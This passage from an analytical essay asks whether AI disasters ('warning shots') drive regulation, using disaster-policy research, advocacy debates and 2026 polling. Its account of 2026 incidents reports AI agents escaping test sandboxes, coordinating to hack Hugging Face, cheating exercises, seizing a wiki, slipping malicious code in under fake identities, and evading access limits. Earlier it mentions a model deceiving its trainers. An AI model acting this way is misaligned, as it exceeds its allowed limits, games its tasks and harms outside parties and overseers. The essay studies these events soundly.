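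But people who repeat the saying start with the rules and look back for the deaths. Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents in a century, ten of them each lead to a major law, and no other major laws pass. Every major law then follows an accident, but 90 per cent of the accidents lead to no major law. Predicting what will happen after the next accident requires counting all 100, including the 90 that changed no major law.

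Accidents are also common enough to precede many laws by chance. If serious accidents happen at random, on average once every two years, 63 per cent of laws passed on randomly chosen dates will follow one within two years. A legislator promoting an old bill will naturally mention the most recent accident, which makes the link between accidents and laws look stronger.

Birkland's table of earthquake laws shares this limitation, since it lists only earthquakes that preceded a measure. Disasters that changed little are harder to remember. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), it did not change people's views on climate change or their willingness to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policies. This finding concerns opinion rather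 than law, but if Helene led to no climate law, a similar table of climate laws would omit it.

Major reforms have followed disasters often enough to suggest that disasters matter, even if most fail to produce reform. The oil spill law supports this view, because Congress had been deadlocked over it for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A disaster may be close to necessary for some reforms without being enough for any of them. The precautions against avian influenza show that reform does not always require a disaster.

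To settle how much disasters contribute, researchers would have to list events by a rule chosen before looking at what followed, such as every industrial accident with at least ten deaths. They would then compare what followed with what happened in similar places that had no accident. Luca and colleagues did this for shootings. Yousaf came closer to an experiment by comparing successful mass shootings with failed ones, where chance may have decided whether anybody died. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes a study of news coverage in which Amber Boydstun and colleagues paired similar events, only one of which had dominated the news.

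The researchers would also have to track the laws for longer than a year. If states with an accident pass a safety law at once and the others pass the same law four years later, a one-year comparison will show a large effect, but a ten-year comparison will show none. The accident would have brought the law forward by four years, which could still save many lives. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand which laws counted as making people safer, with help from engineers who did not know which states had had accidents. Otherwise a reorganization, such as moving FEMA into a new department, would count as a success even if it made no one safer.

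## The case against waiting for an AI warning event

Many people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will persuade the public faster than argument has. Elmore thinks they are wrong to rely on one, but explains why the idea appeals to them. A disaster can overcome denial, because people often discover what they think when something happens. It creates common knowledge, so nobody has to risk looking foolish by raising the subject first. It also makes the issue more prominent in people's minds. Elmore believes most people already distrust AI companies and would support a pause, but care more about other issues.

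*Preparing for a warning shot* adds the political reason that governments find it hard to justify regulating a danger nobody has seen. An accident lets them respond to a failure that has already happened. Some people in the industry have asked for this kind of evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that much stronger measures might become necessary, depending on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time.

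There may be plenty of such evidence. One answer in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI employees will embezzle money, AI assistants will threaten their users and AI soldiers will desert, and that this will convince most people there is a serious problem. But it also says AI warnings may work little better than pandemic warnings have.

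### What people need to know beforehand

Elmore thinks a warning event moves people to act only if they already understand that such an event would mean AI is dangerous and urgent action is needed. They also have to recognise the event quickly and see from it what they can do next.

She describes an imaginary disaster to show what would happen otherwise. An AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units decides that killing the patients would minimize costs and suffering. It kills several thousand of them, perhaps by different means in different hospitals. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. Commentators lament the state of the country's medical technology, and one victim's family suspects that somebody murdered him for what he knew. By the time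 investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. The AI industry may suppress the finding, or people may not believe it. Some who do believe it start debating whether doctors should have kept such patients alive at all. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

The people in this story explain the deaths with the causes they know about, and a higher death toll would not by itself give them a better explanation. Hardly anyone is in denial, at least at first. Elmore does make almost every step go badly, and real investigators might notice within days that all the hospitals used the same software. But it is realistic for the first explanations to come before the evidence.

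Her example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT, which harmed nobody. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to have firm views on what it would mean for a machine to hold a conversation. When she saw one do it, she concluded at once that AI would surpass people in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. She says she had already done most of the thinking beforehand. This shows that prior knowledge can make an event persuasive, but it doesn't ensure that people draw the same conclusion, since many researchers with similar knowledge saw ChatGPT and began building better chatbots.

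Elmore's first requirement is compatible with Buteau's view that a warning has to surprise people, because someone can know what an event would mean without expecting it. A woman who feels well knows what a positive cancer test would mean, and is still shocked to receive one.

Experts also have to agree on what they have seen. Elmore describes an experiment in which an Anthropic model deceived its trainers. She says everyone in AI safety had once regarded this as a reason to shut down development, but when it happened, they argued about whether it was what they had feared. The researchers who ran the experiment also criticised journalists for misreporting it. Elmore counts this as a wasted warning. But she probably overstates how much people had agreed beforehand, and researchers should correct misleading reports even if that makes the public less alarmed.

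Because nobody can predict which accident will come first, Elmore wants to teach people a general outlook rather than specific scenarios. Her organisation believes companies should by default pause the development of more powerful AI. People could ask for a pause after a rogue AI, a cyberattack or a flood of deepfakes, so they would not be left frightened and without a remedy. But if every kind of accident supports a pause, and quiet years never count against one, opponents can fairly say that the accidents are not really evidence.

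### Eight conditions

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, supports an immediate halt to work on more powerful general AI and lists eight conditions that a warning event must meet to lead to effective action. The table summarises its assessment of two of the most often discussed events, a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI and an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

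| Condition | What it requires | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, as AI already helps more people to work on dangerous pathogens | Plausible, as there are many targets and several precedents |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the larger danger | Doubtful, as governments may be too busy with the disease | Plausible, as similar attacks have already happened |
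| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Doubtful, as attacks may become common gradually |
| Unexpected | People had not already predicted it | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |
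| Response available | A credible proposal has well-placed supporters | Not judged | Not judged |

The post does not judge the last condition because it depends on advocates and officials more than on the event.

A pandemic would be frightening enough, but it might be impossible to show that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look like a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but it may keep them only if its software flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag those conversations. The company might also prefer to hide what it found.

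Investigators could more easily detect AI in a cyberattack, for example if the attacker changed code faster than a person could. But people may pay little attention to the attack unless it disrupts their lives. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security world. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down anyway, and Americans queued for petrol.

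Both events would probably make people want more AI. After a pandemic, they would want it to help detect and treat disease. After Anthropic found that attackers had used its Claude model for a hacking campaign in 2025, it argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence.

Two of the conditions rest on assumptions that a reader might reject. The attribution condition requires only that people blame AI, even if they are wrong, so a campaign that exploited a mistake would count as a success. The backlash condition assumes that the right response is to restrain AI, so better disease monitoring after an AI-made pandemic would count as a failure, even if a reader thought it was the right lesson. The post also leaves job losses and rogue AI systems for later research, although a rogue system would be the most direct evidence for its main concern.

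*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes obstacles that could weaken almost any AI warning. People in different political groups get different accounts of the same event. Progress is now so rapid that casual observers can't tell an ordinary advance from an extraordinary one. People also fear different things about AI; at a protest in London in early 2026, concerns reportedly ranged from human extinction to risks to human creativity. Sputnik confirmed a single fear that most Americans shared, whereas several AI accidents might each alarm a different group.

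### Disasters caused by weaker systems

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a clear AI disaster could teach people the wrong lesson. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think a superintelligent system would not act so clumsily that people could stop it, so any disaster that leaves people able to respond would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then take precautions against weak systems but keep trying to build superintelligence.

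Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a system that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, the companies could say that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick. Both arguments have some merit as responses to this attack, which would make them more persuasive. But neither addresses what a superintelligent system might do by itself.

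Yudkowsky and Soares see COVID-19 as a precedent. Biosecurity experts had already warned about gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work, but countries had done little to coordinate and the issue had become more political.

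The argument against waiting assumes that AI systems dangerous in the way its proponents fear won't make clumsy early attempts to cause harm. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect some. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expected retraining to change its goals might act before it was strong enough to succeed. A model might also overestimate its chances, because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. People would learn much more about superintelligence from such a failure than from a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

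People can also learn about a large danger from a small one. American policymakers prepared for an avian influenza pandemic after a few human cases, and California passed earthquake laws after a disaster in Mexico. But in both cases policymakers already understood how the small event related to the large one, as Elmore would require.

Sceptics of AI risk may be harder to move. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, who asked people on both sides of the debate what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.10 per cent and said they would raise it only to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They would raise it to 1 per cent if testers found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

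These numbers are small mainly because the sceptics' initial estimates were so low. Their updates imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the disasters and about 10 for the test result. They would therefore learn more about the risk from a harmless test of the relevant ability than from mass deaths, which supports the view that a disaster can be shocking without bearing on superintelligence. But the sceptics may also have expected a disaster to make governments more careful, which would lower the remaining risk. The worried participants would have lowered their estimates after such disasters, apparently for this reason.

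A warning can also come too late, because the most convincing evidence of a dangerous ability may be a system using it. One researcher, when asked what would change their mind, said an AI system taking control of a data centre. The person who asked fears that by then people might already have lost the ability to prevent a catastrophe.

### Multiplying the conditions

A warning event that has to meet several conditions can easily fail even if each condition is fairly likely. Suppose an AI accident has happened, and that the following invented probabilities apply, each assuming that everything above it has gone well:

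- The accident holds the public's attention: 0.5.
- People recognise that AI caused it: 0.7.
- They take it as a sign of a larger danger, not a fault in one product: 0.5.
- They want restraint rather than faster development: 0.5.
- Governments adopt a useful measure before attention fades: 0.5.

The probability that all five happen is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.044

or about 4 per cent. If there are ten such accidents and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

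1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent. It would take 16 accidents to bring the chance above one half, which is a poor plan if each accident hurts people.

This kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely, because each added condition lowers the product. Eight conditions with a probability of 0.7 each give only 6 per cent. The probabilities also have to be conditional, as they are here. People who see an accident as a sign of a larger danger are probably more likely than others to want restraint, and ignoring this connection makes the result too low.

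The 36 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that a failed warning has no effect on later ones. People may get used to accidents, as Gwern and the Lemoine effect would suggest. If each failure reduces the next accident's chance of success by a fifth, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls to about 18 per cent. But a failed warning can leave people better prepared, as several earthquakes did in California. If each failure raises the next accident's chance of success by a fifth, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 71 per cent.

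How people respond to an accident depends partly on what they do between accidents. Rachit Dubey's experiments on gradual change suggest that people keep adjusting their idea of what is normal. Participants felt more urgency about a warming climate when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature curve. People might likewise be slower to get used to regular reports on whether AI systems have crossed a specific line than to a stream of slightly worse test scores.

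The calculation leaves out accidents that make things worse. If people recognise the danger but respond by racing a rival country, the accident does more harm than it would have if nobody had noticed it.

### The case for preparing

*Preparing for a warning shot* accepts that people may respond badly, but argues that this is a reason to prepare. Preparation is most valuable when an accident could lead to good laws but might not, because it can then change the outcome. In the example above, suppose that advocates can raise the last probability from 0.5 to 0.9 by writing a workable bill and finding supporters for it in advance. The chance that a single accident leads to good laws then rises from 4 to 8 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten independent accidents does so rises from 36 to 56 per cent.

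Past treaties show how preparation can help governments act after a shock. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties within five months, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping other countries deal with them. They could act so quickly largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Work on protecting the ozone layer also began before the shock. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial gases destroy ozone, and by the time researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had set up a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont also came to support regulation once it had profitable substitutes. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. AI has no agency with comparable standing,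 and AI companies have no safer substitute to sell.

Jack_S, a commenter on Elmore's post, prefers the term "windows of opportunity", partly because it avoids seeming to hope for a disaster. He suggests preparing policy proposals and building relationships with officials before a window opens. He would also avoid some ways of talking about AI risk that could reduce advocates' influence now but would seem reasonable after an accident. Elmore agreed with all his suggestions, but replied that advocates who haven't done the groundwork can't step in after an event and expect people to accept their explanation.

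Preparation also carries risks. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that people who expect such an event may exaggerate weak evidence, and that any serious work on the subject should discourage them from manufacturing a warning shot. One commenter thinks people will stop listening if advocates make too many alarming claims, and wants advocates to set a higher bar for what they publicise.

Others doubt that a catastrophe is needed. *Warning shots*, an August 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that people are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, and that open letters or less harmful incidents can change this. It argues that comparisons with ordinary disasters are misleading because politicians could usually survive those disasters, and so could wait to act. According to the post, AI threatens politicians' own lives, so they should treat it as seriously as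 a possible war. The post points out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

That example also weakens the argument, because understanding the bomb led governments to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. Leaders who believe that AI could kill them may still fear a rival's AI more than their own. A commenter on the post also doubts that people will reason their way to concern, since many beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens. But he thinks a vivid fictional scenario could have the same effect as a real disaster.

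### What the two sides dispute

Few people defend waiting and doing nothing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, told Elmore that she was attacking a weak version of the idea. She replied that she had never heard a stronger one, and that the strong version would be her own, in which advocates educate people first. The practical disagreement is then about how advocates should use their time and credibility. If most political change happens in short bursts, they should save some of both for those moments. But advocates should put more into persuading the public now if an event persuades only people who already understand the issue.

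They also disagree about how accidents are useful. A commenter named dsj argues that accidents mainly help engineers, who can study a real failure in detail and learn to prevent it, as investigators do after an aircraft crash. He prefers fixing problems as they arise to a pause, because he thinks research is limited without experience of AI in use.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can't yet learn from failures the way NASA did. After a fire killed the three-man crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Engineers can still learn from these accidents, since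 even an incomplete investigation can reveal a missing safeguard around the system. But relying on fixing problems one at a time is riskier, because a fault that developers have only suppressed may return in a more capable system.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about the size of the danger. Vasco Grilo, who praised Elmore's post, puts the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million and expects people to overreact to AI. If an accident led to a global pause, Elmore would consider the pause a success, while Grilo would consider it an expensive mistake. More evidence about how the public responds to shocks could not settle that disagreement.

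It might be easier to agree on what would count as evidence. One answer to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests designing demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour for particular audiences, such as politicians or military leaders. Before each demonstration, researchers would ask the audience to agree that its success would require action. The answer also suggests similar agreements about real events, so that officials decide in advance which ones should make them act.

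## The AI incidents of 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. This was close to the limited accident that many writers on warning shots had imagined, because the systems escaped a test and harmed a real company but killed nobody. Other organisations then disclosed similar incidents. By December there had also been a US election, a White House agreement on AI and a long run of polls. The year is the best real example so far of how people respond to a warning about AI, but too much happened at once to treat it as an experiment.

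### The break-in and the disclosures after it

OpenAI was running agents, AI models that use software to carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of computer-security exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

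Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, on what surprised her. She had expected to learn that a few agents had got out, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. Cotra had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their exercises, but they had found a cheat that would let them work out the answer to any exercise in the set.

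Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. According to Techdirt, one of the agents it was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using several fake identities to persuade a real volunteer to approve it. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful files. In early September the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, some of them had posed as its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about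 this for many months without disclosing it.

Some of these incidents happened before the July attack but became public after it, so a reader who took each headline as a new escalation would have misread the order of events. The incidents are also not fully independent. The wiki and Hugging Face cases both involved OpenAI agents cooperating to complete their tasks, so together they provide little more evidence than either would alone. The incidents at Anthropic and the British institute add more because they came from tests that other organisations designed.

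### What the companies did

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models could use tools. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

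These pauses are the clearest responses to the incidents themselves. The companies had records of what their agents had done, which left little room for doubt, and they could stop a training run without anyone's permission. In Witte's terms, they faced a threat and had a remedy they could carry out. They may also have hoped to avoid lawsuits and regulation, and a two-week pause costs much less than the halt Elmore wants.

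In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

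The resignation may have moved some senators more than the attack did. On 10 September, LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report about a safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. His resignation added little to what people knew about AI agents, but it may have had the effect Grace described, in which a respected scientist's public worry makes it easier for others to admit to theirs. The senators might also have paid him less attention if the break-in had not come first.

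### What governments did

Some of the year's safety measures came before the attack and cannot be responses to it, so counting everything lawmakers did about AI in 2026 would overstate the attack's effect. On 6 July, several days before the attack, Illinois signed a law requiring audits of AI developers. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced one of the bills that would make the most advanced developers adopt a risk management framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

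President Trump opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' systems. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that does not comply.

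Congress passed nothing before the November elections. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. The next day, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections was almost gone, though a few senators were still trying.

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House members from both parties also started a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents and advise Congress on them. If the caucus works as planned, officials will have their own account of the next incident within days.

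A law is still far from certain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats would therefore need at least four Republican senators to pass a bill. To override a veto, they would need about eleven, along with some thirty Republicans in the House. Democrats also disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them liable for harm. House Democrats have meanwhile asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request needs no new law, but the companies don't have to comply.

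By 4 December, nearly five months after the attack, Congress had still not agreed on a bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas, which include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun campaigning to halt all work on the most advanced AI, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties in about the same time, with the help of an established agency. In 2026 Congress had many proposals, but it lacked agreement on one of them and a president willing to sign it.

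Limits on chip sales to China had the best immediate prospects of any measure, though they had little to do with escaped agents. In late October newspapers began reporting on a scandal about suspected Chinese espionage and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. Members of both parties responded by trying to add the limits to the annual defence bill. The limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not stop an American company's agents from getting out of a test. As with Sputnik, lawmakers from both parties agreed more easily on holding back a rival country than on restraining their own.

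### What the polls asked

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI repeatedly that September, and most of the people they reached were worried.

On 30 September Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed between 24 and 27 September.

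Another poll, by Public First for *Politico*, surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. Forty-eight per cent wanted a pause in development, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

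The wording of these questions affects the answers. People can worry about something they think very unlikely, as many do about plane crashes, so more people will say they are concerned about a risk than will say it is likely. In a poll taken before the July attack, only 27 per cent said extinction from AI was likely. The gap of 46 percentage points between the two differently worded questions is much larger than any change in the answers to a single question during 2026. Someone comparing the two figures could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the attack.

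### The same questions before July

To estimate the attack's effect on public opinion, researchers need answers to the same poll question from before and after it. The question pollsters repeated most often was whether AI is developing too fast.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) followed in February, and YouGov (2026) ran a poll in May. After the attack, YouGov polled again in late July, and the AP-NORC Center ran a poll in September. The AP-NORC results come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the poll's dates come from Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

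| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The two YouGov polls are the closest match. The share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71 per cent in May to 63 per cent in late July. The fall would support Buteau if it meant that the attack had shocked people into denial, but it probably comes from how YouGov treated the undecided. The May answers add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for people who were unsure, while the July answers add up to 89 per cent. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was 71 per cent both times.

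Quinnipiac repeated another question word for word, asking whether AI will do more good than harm in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), before any of the incidents were public. In September 2026 it was 53 per cent. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives the March sample as 1,397 adults. With samples of this size, the difference between the two 2026 polls has a margin of error of about 5 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3, so the attack may have had an effect too small for these polls to detect.

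Opinion was also stable on a Reuters/Ipsos poll question much more closely related to the July attack. In early October, 62 per cent of registered voters thought that AI could get out of control and endanger the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

Worry had been growing for other reasons. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on interviews from 22 to 28 June, describes a long rise in concern and increasing fear for jobs. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent. Opinion on AI can evidently move by eight or nine points in either direction without a break-in by an AI agent.

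The attack may have affected people in ways these polls did not detect. Someone who already thought in May that AI was moving too fast could have become much more worried by July and still given the same answer. The Quinnipiac question is about daily life, and the attack did not affect most people's daily lives. But the answers to the repeated questions show no sign of a large shift in either direction.

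### Why the September figures cannot isolate the attack

Even a clear rise between June and September would have been hard to attribute to the break-in. By late September Americans had also heard about Anthropic's incidents, the METR report, the wiki, a researcher's resignation and the head of an AI company asking for a slowdown. Election candidates were talking about AI constantly. *Politico*'s pollsters began interviewing the day after Amodei's essay appeared, so their figures may reflect the essay more than anything that happened in July.

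No group in the country missed the news, so there was also no comparison group like the unflooded communities in Gallagher's study. Researchers could better measure the effect with a survey that interviewed people every day that month. If the pollster assigned interview days at random, people who answered on 14 July and people who answered on 24 July would differ mainly in what they had heard. With 1,200 interviews in each group, the comparison could detect a change of about 5 points. It would measure only the immediate effect, not whether it lasted until Congress returned.

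### Whether people cared more

If Elmore is right that people already distrust AI companies but care more about other issues, a warning event could matter by making AI a higher priority for them, even if it changed nobody's opinion.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, just before the attack. While 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

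Five months later, 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. This figure cannot be compared with the 6 per cent in June because the two questions differ too much. Voters in June had to choose two issues from everything on their minds, while those in November only had to say whether AI and data centres had mattered, and could also call the economy, immigration and health care major factors.

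The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together. Many Americans blame data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, for higher electricity bills. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, utility bills and the safety of children who use chatbots as the AI issues candidates campaigned on. A voter whose electricity bill had doubled could therefore truthfully call AI and data centres a major factor without having heard of Hugging Face.

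These priorities match the earlier tests of messages about AI, in which those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. They also match Quinnipiac's September finding that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. AI probably became more salient during 2026, but the concerns that won votes seem to have been mostly about harms that people could see in their own lives.

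### People who were not alarmed

The most careful dismissal of the incidents is an objection to the word "rogue". In Techdirt, Glyn Moody argues that talk of agents "going rogue" unhelpfully treats software as if it were human, which suits headlines but hides more important issues. METR's findings give this objection some support. The agents were trying to do well in the exercises they were given, not turning against them, though they used means that nobody had allowed.

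Moody describes the three incidents in detail, calls parts of them worrying and reports the calls for a slowdown, so he is not in denial. He disputes how the incidents should be described. His objection matters less than it might appear to, because the fear of losing control of AI does not depend on the AI being malicious. A burglar who steals exam papers from a school may bear it no ill will, but the school still needs better locks, and its staff would worry if 700 people had organised the burglary in a week.

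Readers disagree more substantially about what the break-in is evidence of. One may think it shows that capable agents will break rules whenever that helps them reach a goal. Another may think it mainly shows that OpenAI ran a careless test of hacking ability on systems it had trained to hack. On the second view, such an attack was fairly likely whether or not advanced AI will be hard to control, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the reader's mind.

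The two readers could test their views against future incidents. If carelessness was the problem, incidents should become rare once the companies repair their test environments. If the problem is in how the agents pursue goals, new incidents should keep appearing in places nobody thought to secure. OpenAI's incident of 20 September, a month after its first pause, is mild evidence for the second view. But a month is little time for repairs, and companies that look hard for incidents will find more of them.

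Others doubted the motives behind the warnings. In the *Politico* poll, 26 per cent thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction do so as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful, while about half thought the warnings sincere. It is reasonable to ask what a company gains by warning about its own product. This doubt applies less to the July attack, which Hugging Face reported as the victim and METR investigated without pay. The poll question was not about the attack, so a respondent could doubt Altman's motives and still believe the METR report. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but nearly as many were worried about human survival, so many people distrusted the companies and still feared the technology.

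Some people were resigned. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He believes in the danger but feels helpless to prevent it. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, expected AI to keep progressing quickly but said that the speed did not bother her. She did worry about laziness and the loss of personal connections, so she had evidently thought about the subject and reached a different view.

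### Where denial might be hiding

Partisan differences are a more promising place to look. In a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,989 adults, 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and liberals and conservatives hardly differed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 per cent.

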